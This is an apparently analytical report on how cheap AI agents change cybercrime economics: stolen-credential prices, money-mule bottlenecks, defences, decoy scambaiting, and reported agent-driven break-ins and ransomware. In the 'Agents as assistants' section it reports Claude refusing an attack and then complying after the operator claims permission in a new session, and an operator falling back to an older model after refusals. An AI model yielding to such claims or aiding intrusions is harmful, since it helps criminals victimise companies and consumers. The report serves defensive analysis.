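| Cheaper to steal | $6.67 | 667 |
| Both | $9.33 | 933 |

When stolen credentials become cheaper to use, both their price and the number sold rise. The price rises by only $4, so buyers keep half of the saving and the thieves get the rest. Cheaper theft also increases sales, but it lowers the price. When both costs fall, sales nearly double and the price barely changes. If the cost of stealing had fallen by a quarter instead of a half, the price would have risen to $12.

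The price would barely change even if the market almost doubled. The number of sales is more informative, but it is harder to observe, and one stolen log sold to five people counts as five sales.

In a market with a lot of unsold stock, agents might increase sales before they affect prices. Most of the profiles that Campobasso and Allodi tracked never sold. If agents made more of them worth trying, a larger share would sell, especially of the cheap profiles from poorer countries, and prices could stay the same. Russian Market may work this way, since Rapid7 found that its sellers all asked about the same price for a log.

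Agents should affect the price of hijacking for hire differently, because the seller of that service does the work of breaking into the account. An agent that researches the victim and writes the phishing emails lowers the seller's costs, so competition should reduce the price and increase the number of jobs.

### A large fall in the price of corporate access

The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 three years later, according to Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026). The figures come from the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ and appear in a report by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

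What agents did in 2026 can't have caused the price to fall from $1,427 to $439, because it had already reached $439 when the year began. About three-quarters of the fall had happened by 2025, when the average was roughly $671, according to the training organisation SANS. The security company Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) nonetheless attributes the same fall to a glut caused by agents that automate break-ins, which it states criminals released during the first half of 2026.

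Earlier AI tools may have contributed to the fall in price. Chainalysis lists AI-assisted tools as one of several causes, along with the spread of stealer logs and more organised ways of producing access. The Record reports that Darkweb IQ describes an oversupply of cheap access with limited practical use. This seems to fit the cheaper-theft row of the table, as does brokers' income. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers, the same as in previous years. If their income held steady while the average price halved between 2023 and 2025, they must have sold about twice as much. This inference is rough, because Chainalysis can count only the payments it recognises, and the average price may not be what buyers paid.

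The price could also have fallen because brokers were selling access to smaller companies. Cyberint found that companies with revenues of $5 million to $50 million made up 60.5% of listings in 2024, after a shift towards smaller targets. Buyers may also expect to earn less from each break-in. Flashpoint puts the share of ransomware victims who pay at 28%, possibly the lowest ever, although those who pay are paying more.

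By contrast, Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that the average asking price rose from $2,726 in the second half of 2024 to $113,275 in the second half of 2025. Rapid7 concludes that brokers have moved to larger victims and become greedier. But it also added two forums to the three it had studied before, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. The other, RAMP, averaged about $6,400. To produce the overall average, sellers on DarkForums must have asked for an average of about $260,000, and nobody knows how many of them got it.

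Among the forums that Rapid7 covered in both years, asking prices rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums. Larger victims can't explain the increase on Exploit, because the victims' claimed average revenue fell from $314 million to $58 million over the same period.

Average prices are a bad guide to what most buyers pay, because a few very expensive listings can raise the average. In Rapid7's earlier data, the average was just over $2,700, but the largest group of sales, 39%, was priced at $500 to $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*.

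### What else moves prices

Police operations change the supply. After police seized Genesis Market, a large shop for stolen logins, in April 2023, Russian Market grew faster, according to a timeline by the security company DeepStrike. BetaNews reports that some of the trade in logs moved to the messaging app Telegram. In May 2025, authorities and companies disrupted Lumma, an infostealer that had accounted for nearly 92% of ReliaQuest's alerts about logs on Russian Market in late 2024.

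Losing a supplier that large should raise prices, at least for a while. DeepStrike reports that sellers still offered about 30,000 logs a month at around $10 in the first half of 2025, but most of that period came before the disruption. Other malware soon filled the gap. According to DarkOwl's *Stealer Logs*, a rival called Rhadamanthys led the market until police shut down its servers in November, and Vidar 2.0 had taken over by January 2026. If a price rises after a takedown and then falls as replacements arrive, the change could easily be mistaken for the effect of a new tool that criminals adopted in the meantime.

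Old data lower the average price without making fresh data any cheaper. Buyers strongly prefer fresh data. On the profile market, 58% of the sales that Campobasso and Allodi observed happened on the first day. If sellers keep adding recycled credentials to their stock, the average listing gets worse each year, and the average price falls.

Better logins make stolen passwords less useful. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that works only on the real website, so the user has nothing to type into a fake one. Suppose that passkeys halve the chance that the credential in the earlier example works, from 2% to 1%, while agents cut the cost of using it from $10 to $2. The highest bid is then

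1% × $1,000 − $2 = $8

Without agents, the credential would have been worth nothing. It would still look as if they had made no difference, because the credential is worth less than the $10 it was worth before either change.

Passkeys protect the login, but a thief can still steal the session token that the website issues afterwards. As passwords lose value, more of a log's value comes from its tokens. The log's price might stay at $10 throughout, even though buyers are paying more for the tokens and less for the passwords.

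Campobasso and Allodi's two studies may show an early stage of this change. Browsers keep session tokens, among other things, in small files called cookies. In the 2020 study, the number of cookies in a profile had no measurable effect on its price. In the 2021 sales, the browser and its cookies accounted for about 40% of the variation in what buyers chose. The comparison is loose because one study examined prices and the other purchases. Some buyers may also have preferred Chrome because the market's own software ran on it.

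An agent's speed is also more valuable with tokens, since many of them stop working within hours or days. If starting sooner raised the chance of success in the original example from 2% to 3%, the highest bid would rise from $10 to $20, a bigger increase than from cutting the cost of use to $2.

Researchers may also be seeing less of the market. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that activity on cybercrime forums has declined and some of it has moved to chat channels, where messages are more likely to disappear. On XSS, once the busiest of the forums Rapid7 tracked for sales of corporate access, sales threads fell from almost 200 in 2024 to about 20 in the second half of 2025. If the sellers with the best goods move to private channels first, prices on public forums will fall for a reason unrelated to agents.

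## Does cheaper attack labour raise the total amount stolen?

A thief whose costs fall will usually attack more people and steal more. But if costs fall for all thieves, the total amount stolen may grow slowly or even fall, even if attempts multiply, because thieves share a limited supply of money mules, compete for many of the same victims and face defenders who respond when attacks increase.

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den* (2021), treat cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship, in which a new crime starts, grows and eventually levels off. Hughes and colleagues summarise their account as six stages. Applied to stolen credentials, it looks roughly like this:

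| Stage | Example in credential theft | What cheap AI labour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | People bank and work online | Little |
| Barriers to entry | Skills, tools and contacts | Lowers the need for skill |
| Pathways to scale | Automation, renting tools to others | Makes growth easier |
| Bottlenecks | Mules, customer handling | Depends on the task |
| Absent or frustrated defenders | Police in another country | Helps both sides |
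| Saturation | Thieves competing for the same victims | Brings it closer |

Criminals also struggle to finance growth. On the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compared them to people running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", because they have no outside investors and must expand out of profits. An agent that costs a few cents per run suits them because they can pay for it out of those profits.

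### Why a bank password is not enough

In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks promise a full refund. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) that banks could not afford this promise if a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace. Any customer could send her savings to an account she secretly controlled, deny having done it and collect the refund. Florêncio and Herley therefore infer that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that requires only a password.

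This is why a thief needs a mule. In their example, a thief sends $9,000 from a stolen account to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100 through a service such as Western Union. The mule shows identification and signs for the second payment, so nobody can undo it. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

| | Before the bank finds out | Afterwards |
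|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief ends up with exactly what the mule loses. If the mule can't pay, one of the banks is left with the debt.

Banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money, so each mule is useful only briefly. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer. Researchers who examined a network of infected computers called Torpig found 8,310 bank logins in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, emptying all those accounts would take about 303,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley also cite a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Their earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), identified mule recruitment as the bottleneck in online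 fraud.

Suppose a gang has 10,000 bank logins and 100 mules, each able to receive only one transfer. An agent that steals another 90,000 logins adds nothing to the gang's income. An agent that finds the 100 richest accounts could raise the average transfer from $3,000 to $9,000, and the gang's income from $300,000 to $900,000. But the gang can't easily raise the average much further, because thieves usually keep transfers just below $10,000 to avoid a report to the authorities.

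Agents might instead steal amounts too small for anyone to notice. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a thief who wanted an even chance of taking $10,000 in 1,000 small transfers would need to keep the chance of detection below 0.07% per transfer. An agent could spread those transfers over 1,000 victims so that no one lost more than $10, but the money would still have to reach a mule's account, and one complaint could be enough for a bank to freeze that account.

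Some evidence suggests that getting the money out is as hard as this argument implies. In five thefts from small businesses that the journalist Brian Krebs chose to cover, banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million taken, but these cases may not be typical. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of eight anonymous online markets, found that cash-out services had the most listings and the largest revenue. That fits with cashing out being the hard part, but it also means that a thief with money can buy help with it.

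### Payments that nobody can reverse

Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to the bank accounts of US consumers. Much of what thieves steal now moves in other ways.

Instant payments weaken the argument most directly. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) reports a US Senate investigation's findings on Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks. Its three largest owner banks reimbursed victims of unauthorised fraud only 38% of the time in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. When a fraudster had persuaded the victim to make the payment, the figure was 12%. Florêncio and Herley inferred from full refunds that transfers were reversible, but most of these Zelle payments were not refunded.

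A thief who uses instant payments still needs accounts to receive the money, but may need fewer of them. Florêncio and Herley point out that a thief who can get five transfers through each receiving account before the bank freezes it needs only a fifth as many accounts. Agents could reduce the number needed in this way by emptying several victims' accounts within the same few minutes, even if the agents recruited no mules.

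Cryptocurrency payments cannot be reversed, and a thief can create a wallet without showing identification. Someone who steals cryptocurrency directly therefore doesn't need a mule to prevent the payment from being reversed. They may still need one to turn it into ordinary money at an exchange that checks its customers' identities. A thief who starts with a bank login must first get the money out of the bank to benefit from these features of cryptocurrency.

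Extortion avoids the problem, because the victim decides to pay. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* gives cryptocurrency payments as an example of a collection method that is not a bottleneck. Extortion has a different limit, because most ransomware victims refuse to pay.

The shortage of mules should therefore limit theft from consumer bank accounts much more than it limits extortion or cryptocurrency theft. Cheaper labour gives criminals a reason to move to crimes that need fewer mules.

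### When only one stage gets cheaper

Even without an absolute limit on mules, cheap labour at one stage reduces the total cost by less than people might expect. Suppose that a theft costs $100 in all, and that $30 of this pays for work an agent can do. If the agent does that work for a tenth of the price, it costs $3, and the whole theft costs $73. A tenfold saving at one stage has reduced the total by 27%. In general, if a stage makes up a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper,

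new total cost = old total cost × (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of cost that agents affect | Total saving if that work becomes ten times cheaper | Total saving if it becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 30% |
| 60% | 54% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

How much of the work agents can do matters much more than whether they do it at a tenth of the cost or for free. The phishing costs in the earlier experiments covered little beyond sending an email and getting a click, so they aren't enough to estimate how much of the work in a whole theft agents can do.

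This calculation assumes that criminals can buy as much of everything else as they want at the same price. If mules are scarce, gangs with more logins will compete for them. In the $100 example, a gang that had been spending $70 on cash-out and other costs could now spend up to $97 on them without being worse off. Most of the savings might then go to the people who control mules rather than to the thieves who use agents. Higher commissions would presumably attract more mules, so thefts would increase somewhat. A rising price for mules would be a useful sign that agents had made the earlier stages cheaper.

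Golden Gate Institute sets a stricter test. It expects AI to increase attacks significantly only if AI helps with every step that limits their number, more attacks would not provoke a strong response, and AI helps attackers more than defenders. The first condition is right when a limiting step can't expand at all. If criminals can expand that step at extra cost, AI's help with the other steps still leads to some extra thefts, though fewer than the savings at those steps would suggest.

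### When thieves compete for the same victims

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in waters open to anyone. More boats arrive as long as the average catch pays better than other work. Eventually the boats catch fish faster than the fish can reproduce, and the total catch shrinks. In phishing, the stock is the money thieves could get by tricking people. Thieves deplete it by stealing and by making victims more careful with what they have left. The stock grows back over time, but no thief can keep others away from part of it while it recovers.

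Suppose, with invented figures, that the pool would hold $10,000 if nobody phished. Each unit of effort takes 1% of the pool per year and, in the long run, leaves the pool $100 smaller. With E units of effort,

total take = 1% × E × (10,000 − 100E) = 100E − E²

The average take is therefore 100 − E dollars per unit of effort. If a unit costs $60, including what the thief could have earned elsewhere, newcomers will keep arriving until the average take falls to $60. That happens at 40 units, when the total take is $2,400. If the cost then falls to $20, effort doubles to 80 units and the total take falls to $1,600.

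| Cost per unit of effort | Units of effort | Total take |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| $60 | 40 | $2,400 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| $40 | 60 | $2,400 |
| $20 | 80 | $1,600 |

In every row, thieves spend as much as they steal, so on average they are no better off than in other work. As Herley told Dark Reading for *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs".

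Cheaper phishing doesn't always reduce the total take, though. As the cost falls from $60, the total take rises slightly from $2,400, and it drops below that level only once the cost is under $40. The 27% saving from the previous example would cut the cost from $60 to $43.80, which would raise effort by about 40% and the total take by less than 3%, to about $2,460.

Herley and Florêncio thought that phishing was already past the peak, so any further fall in the cost of attacks would reduce the total stolen. One of their reasons was a survey estimate that 66% of people had already received phishing emails, which left no large group of new people to target. But people who receive a phishing email and aren't fooled still have money to steal, so the estimate is weak evidence that the money available to phishers was running low.

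The figures also describe the long run, and victims can lose much more during the transition. At 40 units of effort, the pool holds $6,000. If effort jumped to 80 units overnight, thieves would at first steal 80% of that per year, or $4,800, twice as much as before. The annual total would fall to $1,600 only after the pool had shrunk, which can take years. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers of the 1620s, whose unusually high profits from raiding Spanish and French ships disappeared within four years. Agents could therefore cause a temporary increase in theft even if the model is right about the long run.

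Phishing resembles this fishery when anyone can join and everybody goes after the same people. Bulk lists of leaked passwords are a good example, since thousands of thieves may try the same login and only the first finds any money. The resemblance is weaker in three situations:

- Newcomers can't easily enter. If a shortage of mules kept effort at 40 units, a fall in cost to $20 would leave the total take at $2,400, and the gangs with mules would make a profit of $1,600.
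- Agents open new waters. If they also made a second pool of the same size worth phishing, such as people whose language no gang could previously write in, each pool would yield $1,600 at a cost of $20. The total would be $3,200.
- One theft doesn't spoil the next. A company that pays a ransom may become more careful, but other companies can still be just as willing to pay.

The second seems the most important for agents, because they make it cheap to read through the long tail of neglected accounts.

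The evidence on total losses is too poor to settle the question. Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a fake page, that thieves got into half of those users' accounts, and that each of those victims lost $200. They said the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, but it was still about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey estimate. A low total is consistent with their model, but it could also mean that phishing is hard.

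They also thought that losses were probably falling as technology made phishing easier. Satyam and colleagues cite figures showing that losses US consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission rose from $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. These figures are an imperfect test of that view, because they cover all kinds of fraud and much of the growth came from payments that victims made themselves. Still, the rise makes it harder to assume that competition will keep losses down.

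A smaller total wouldn't necessarily mean less harm either. When effort doubles in the example, people have to deal with many more attacks, and those who recover their money still lose time. Herley and Florêncio thought the damage to trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the stolen money.

### Where defences raise the cost of a theft

Defenders can raise the cost of each successful theft, but some defences do so much more than others. Suppose that an attempt to get into an account costs $1 by hand, and that one in 50 gets far enough for the thief to send a payment. Each payment uses up a mule account that costs $200, and half of the payments go through. Then

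cost per theft = (attempts per payment × cost per attempt + cost of the mule) ÷ share of payments that go through

By hand, this comes to ($50 + $200) ÷ 0.5, or $500. An agent that makes attempts for ten cents each reduces it to $410. The remaining rows add one defence at a time to the agent's figure. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Cost per theft |
|---|---|
| Attempts by hand | $500 |
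| Attempts by agent | $410 |
| Rate limits add ten cents to each attempt | $420 |
| AI filters stop four in five attempts | $450 |
| A second login check stops nine in ten attempts | $500 |
| Payment delays cut the share that goes through from one in two to one in ten | $2,050 |

A rate limit caps the number of logins from one computer or connection, so the thief has to pay for more connections. This is a serious obstacle to guessing passwords, but a minor one for a thief who needs only one try per account. AI filters block fraudulent messages before anyone reads them, and each blocked message costs the thief only ten cents.

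Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, has a larger effect and in this example exactly cancels the agent's tenfold saving. Thieves can respond by tricking people into revealing their login codes, as the FBI has described. Passkeys prevent that trick, but not the theft of session tokens.

Payment delays have the largest effect because each failure now wastes a $200 mule account instead of a ten-cent attempt. They also reduce what a buyer would pay for a stolen login. If the thief needed no mule, the agent would cut the cost per theft from $100 to $10, and the second login check would raise it back to $100. Defences at login therefore matter most for crimes such as cryptocurrency theft, where there may be no later chance to stop the payment.

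Most payments are honest, so a bank that delayed all of them to catch a few thieves would soon lose customers. The bank faces its own version of Herley's targeting problem, in which a false positive is an honest customer whose payment it blocks. AI that was better at telling thefts from honest payments would let the bank stop more thefts without blocking more honest customers.

Garg and Dev hypothesise, without data, that AI will narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, whoever starts ahead. They expect it to help the defender more when an attacker needs only one employee to make a mistake, which gives the attacker the advantage. They expect it to help the attacker more when the attacker has to get past several defences in a row, which gives the defender the advantage.

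If a thief must complete five steps and has a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. If an AI agent raises the chance at each step to 70%, about 17% succeed, more than five times as many. With a single step, the same improvement would raise successes by only 40%. Agents may therefore cause the largest proportional rise in successful attacks at the organisations that have invested the most in layers of defence, although these would still be much safer than organisations with only one.

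### When the victim might be a chatbot

Satyam and colleagues modelled a more aggressive defence, in which AI agents pose as victims to waste scammers' time and learn the details of their mule accounts. The scammer doesn't know whether the victim is real. Each reply looks reassuring, ambiguous or suspicious, and the scammer updates the probability that the victim is real, then decides whether to continue, test the other side or give up. The scammer gains 100 points when a real victim pays, loses 5 for each turn with a decoy, and loses 20 for giving up.

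The researchers simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting. When 30% of the apparent victims were decoys, scammers got money from 53% of the real victims and revealed a mule account to 23% of the decoys. Scamming became unprofitable when decoys made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of the people scammers talked to. For that, defenders would need 12 to 15 decoys for every 10 real victims talking to a scammer.

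That threshold depends on how much scammers lose on each conversation with a decoy. In the 30% setting, they gained an average of 53 points from each real victim and lost 32 to each decoy. If those averages stayed the same, scammers would break even when decoys made up 62% of conversations, close to the model's result. But if an agent cut the loss per decoy to an eighth, or about 4 points, the break-even share would rise to roughly 93%.

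Exposing mules holds up better than wasting scammers' time. The researchers also simulated whole campaigns, in which a scammer started with 50 mule accounts and lost one whenever a decoy obtained its details. Every campaign ended when the mules ran out. Multiplying the number of conversations by the average payoff gives the scammer's total:

| Change | Conversations before mules ran out | Scammer's total payoff |
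|---|---|---|
| Contacting people eight times faster | 681 → 672 | 16,200 → 15,900 |
| Conversations eight times cheaper | 758 → 543 | 22,200 → 21,800 |
| Same decoys spread over eight times as many people | 1,077 → 3,934 | 29,400 → 203,800 |

Scammers who worked faster used up their mules sooner and earned no more money. Cheaper conversations raised the payoff from each one, but scammers also stayed longer with decoys and exposed their mules sooner, so the total hardly changed. Scammers gained much more only when they reached so many people that they rarely met a decoy. An AI agent that can talk to far more people might give them that advantage, unless defenders added decoys at the same rate.

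Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions that scammers can't recruit new mules and lose mule accounts only to decoys. Satyam and colleagues present their thresholds as features of the model, not as forecasts. They also conclude that defenders gain the advantage when both sides improve at the same pace, because decoys' better imitation of victims matters more than scammers' better detection of decoys. However, their "equal pace" comparison gives defenders the higher score at every step after the start, for example 0.75 for imitation against 0.5 for detection. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so it is hard to know what an equal pace would be.

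### Agents that recruit mules and handle customers

Every limit on cash-out weakens if agents can also do the work of cashing out. Recruiting a mule is a kind of fraud. Criminals offer a job as a "secret shopper" or an account manager for a foreign company, answer the applicant's questions and then insist that the first payment is urgent. A chatbot that can talk someone into a fraudulent investment could presumably recruit mules too.

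Recruiters who used agents would still need real people with bank accounts. Florêncio and Herley think that only a small part of the population can be persuaded to move stolen money through their accounts, and that these people are probably among the poorest. If all recruiters used agents, they might soon be competing for the same people, as boats in a fishery compete for the same fish, while banks froze the accounts of those already recruited.

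Dealing with customers looks easier to automate. Garg and Dev expect criminal groups to use language models for customer support, as ordinary companies do, and Golden Gate Institute suggests that an agent could explain to extortion victims how to pay. Hughes and colleagues note that much of the AI industry's effort goes into tools for project management, finance and staffing, which would suit criminal businesses too. Better translation could also let these businesses hire and sell across languages. So far, Hughes and colleagues have found little disruption of this kind and some signs of saturation on criminal forums.

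Suppose that in the theft that costs $100 to carry out, recruitment and customer handling account for $40, on top of the $30 of work that agents had already taken over. If all $70 of work becomes ten times cheaper, the theft costs $37 to carry out. That is a saving of 63%, compared with 27% when only the $30 of work became cheaper. Criminals who face no other limit would have much more reason to expand.

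But scarce mules also keep competitors out. In the fishery example, a 63% saving would cut the cost of a unit of effort from $60 to $22.20. Effort would nearly double, and the total take would eventually fall to about $1,730. The two reasons for expecting losses to grow slowly therefore can't be added together, because thieves can't expand while mules remain scarce, and more thieves will compete for the same money if agents make mules plentiful. Losses would grow most if agents made cash-out easier and also made it worthwhile to attack victims whom thieves had ignored.

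New defences may not reach those victims. Suppose that thieves make 1,000 successful thefts a year, spread evenly over all accounts, and that 80% of accounts get a defence that stops nine thefts in ten. If nothing else changed, the total would fall to 280. If thieves instead moved their effort to the unprotected accounts and tripled the thefts there, from 200 to 600, the total would still fall by about a third, to 680, but people without the defence would be worse off than before.

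Small businesses are particularly vulnerable. Florêncio and Herley note that these businesses have more money than consumers, lack the controls of large companies and fall outside Regulation E. They calculated that thieves who took $10,000 from 1% of the 1.25 million US businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees would make $125 million a year, and used this figure to show that the opportunity was smaller than people claimed. The 1% was an assumption about what thieves could manage at the time. If agents let thieves reach 3%, the same calculation would give $375 million a year, even if consumer losses did not rise.

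## What have criminals been observed doing with agents?

Criminals are already using agents to break into companies and steal credentials and card numbers, often spending only tens of dollars per target. The published cases show much more about what agents can do in an attack than about how much the attacks earned. Studies of criminal forums have found that AI changed little for most people who post there, although the largest study covers only the period up to December 2025.

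### Card theft at tens of dollars per target

The best cost figures come from a server that one criminal used to attack online retailers. The security company Gambit recovered the server, and Sela (2026) reconstructed the campaign from it in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*. The criminal launched 105 attacks between 10 and 15 September 2026 and got into at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The whole campaign, which began in July, yielded at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies.

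The operator automated most of the work with three free, open-source programs. One searched for weaknesses, another tried to break in, and the third passed on the operator's instructions. The operator typed 1,951 prompts, most a few words long, to start an attack or suggest what to try next.

In the four weeks to 25 August, the operator spent $7,006 on AI models. Use then roughly doubled for three weeks, and Sela estimates the total at $12,000 to $18,000. The $25 in the title is the average cost of an attempt, based on 101 completed scans that cost $3 to $79 each. If each of the 105 attacks cost $25, the 27 successes cost about $100 each. Dividing the entire model bill by 27 gives $440 to $670 per success, but that is too high because the operator also got into dozens of other companies.

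Those figures are close to $439, the average price of access to a company's network in early 2026. Someone who paid this much to break into typical small companies and then sold the access might make very little. Access to some of these victims would have been worth far more, since they included a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company.

The operator's time probably cost less than the models did. Even if each prompt took ten minutes of reading and typing, that time would have cost about $11,200 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour. Cheaper models would therefore save this operator thousands of dollars, unlike the phisher in the 2024 experiment, whose main cost was human time.

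Gambit confirmed many of the break-ins from the stolen data or from malicious code on the shops' websites. For others, it relied on the agents' claims of success, supported by logs. The count may also be too low, because the records of 57 of the 105 attacks were missing. In at least one case, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim company's data, which earned the criminal nothing.

A second campaign used two of the same programs. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reports the theft of 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the operator tried 26 companies between 17 and 25 November at about $3 each. The total was about $78, or $26 for each processor that lost cards, although the $3 may not include the cost of extracting them. About 400,000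 of the cards had not expired. SOCRadar has not linked the campaign to a known group, so the same person could be behind both campaigns.

The first operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 to obtain 600,000 cards, or two to three cents per card. Nobody has reported what either operator earned, and SOCRadar had not seen its batch for sale. Criminals already had plenty of card numbers. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* counted more than 142 million stolen card records offered for sale that year, 19% fewer than in 2024. The two campaigns together would add less than 1% to that supply.

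### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google's threat researchers described a faster attack in September 2026. Riley's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt, instructions for agents and prepared playbooks. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing errors and changing network addresses without the criminal's help. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the credentials belonged to third parties, so the criminal was using the first victim's systems to attack others.

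The speed is more unusual than the quantity. The Torpig network collected over 8,000 bank logins in ten days, long before language models. Automated theft on this scale used to depend on software that someone had written and tested in advance. With an agent that can fix its own errors, criminals can skip some of that preparation.

Google said in the same report that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. The six-hour theft is consistent with this, because a person had first broken in and prepared the playbooks. Google also described a suspected Chinese espionage group that tried to build a system that could carry out the early stages of a break-in on its own, but did not succeed. The report covers April to June, before Gambit's retail case began, but the operator in that case also chose targets and gave instructions throughout.

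Google has described attackers' use of AI in stronger terms over the year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" in February, and by May the group was writing of "industrial-scale" use. In September, its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News that all attackers could be assumed to use AI and to have benefited from it. These are informed judgements by people who investigate break-ins, but they don't measure how much more criminals steal by using AI.

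AI played a smaller part in two other large thefts of credentials. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an AI-assisted operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, whose operator was testing and sorting the stolen credentials to find the most useful ones. The other operation, Zerofot, collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 computers between 5 April and 23 May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. Its operator had AI coding tools write a scanner that searched the internet for files people had exposed by accident. The finished scanner was ordinary software that could search more computers without AI, so AI mainly reduced the fixed cost of writing it.

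The way such thieves make money seems to have changed less. The Hacker News reports that TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals credentials by planting malware in widely used software packages, either sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion groups. Criminals already profited from stolen credentials in both ways before agents.

### A ransom that the criminal could not collect

In late June 2026, a criminal whom the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer used an agent in a ransomware attack. Sysdig called it the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware attack from end to end. The agent ran more than 600 pieces of code, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. When one failed, the agent worked out why and was running a corrected version 31 seconds later.

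A person still chose the victim and set up the servers for the attack. The agent also logged in to the victim's database with an administrator's password that it had not found on the victim's systems. The criminal had probably got the password from an earlier break-in, in which case the automated attack still relied on conventional credential theft.

The attack contained mistakes that would have prevented any profit. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that Forkast identifies as a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation. Sysdig thinks the model probably made this mistake, although the criminal may have put the address there as a placeholder. A victim who paid would have sent the money to the wrong address, and still could not have recovered the files because nobody had kept the keys to unlock them. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*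 (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who compared the criminal's behaviour to an amateur's.

Michael Clark of Sysdig drew nearly the opposite lesson. He told CyberScoop that running a ransomware operation now required only the money to run an agent, rather than skill. Both men could be right. For this attack, agents could greatly increase harm by letting amateurs lock a company's database, even if criminals earn no more money from it.

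### Unauthorised payments in India

Few published cases involve money leaving a victim's account. In November 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, warned that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at financial companies and payment processors. The attackers altered business records or approval arrangements and then let the normal payment process run, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). CERT-In did not disclose how much the companies had paid or who was responsible.

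The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, another government agency, reported that attacks on banks and other lenders had led to "multi-crore" unauthorised transactions. A crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000, so the total was at least several hundred thousand dollars. It is not known how much of the money the banks recovered or how much the attackers paid the people who received it for them.

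CERT-In found that agents in one campaign had cut the time from first access to final impact from days to a few hours. This gives a company less time to notice altered records before the money leaves. It could also let a gang attack more companies in a week, if it had enough accounts to receive the payments. The agency separately warned of a group attacking financial companies with several automated hacking tools, including Cairn, one of the free programs used in the retail and payment-processor campaigns. A newcomer can therefore start without paying anyone to build an agent.

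### Agents as assistants

In other attacks, people directed the work more closely. Help Net Security describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against six organisations in late June 2026. The operator asked which of one victim's databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them. That judgment of what stolen access is worth used to require a person who understood the victim's business.

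The agent's mistakes also caused problems for the same operator. At an Australian energy company, Claude uploaded a faulty firewall configuration and the firewall became unreachable. In another attack, Claude refused to continue because nobody had shown that the victim had agreed to a test. This barely hindered the operator, who opened a new session and claimed to have permission, after which Claude complied.

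AI companies publish reports on customers they catch misusing their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up methods they already used, and were not gaining new abilities from its models. Anthropic has also reported that spies used its coding agent to run common hacking tools on a larger scale, but Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of those attempts failed.

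The companies can read exactly what a customer asked a model to do, which outsiders rarely can. But they see only their own customers, and a ransom demand in a chat log doesn't prove that anyone paid. They would also have missed much of the retail campaign, whose operator used Chinese models for the scanning and break-ins and an older Claude model to direct the work after newer ones refused.

The main cases compare as follows. Costs cover model use only.

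| Case | What people did | What the attackers got | Known cost | Known income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailers (Sela) | Typed 1,951 prompts | Access to at least 27 companies in six days; 600,000 cards over the campaign | $12,000–18,000 | None |
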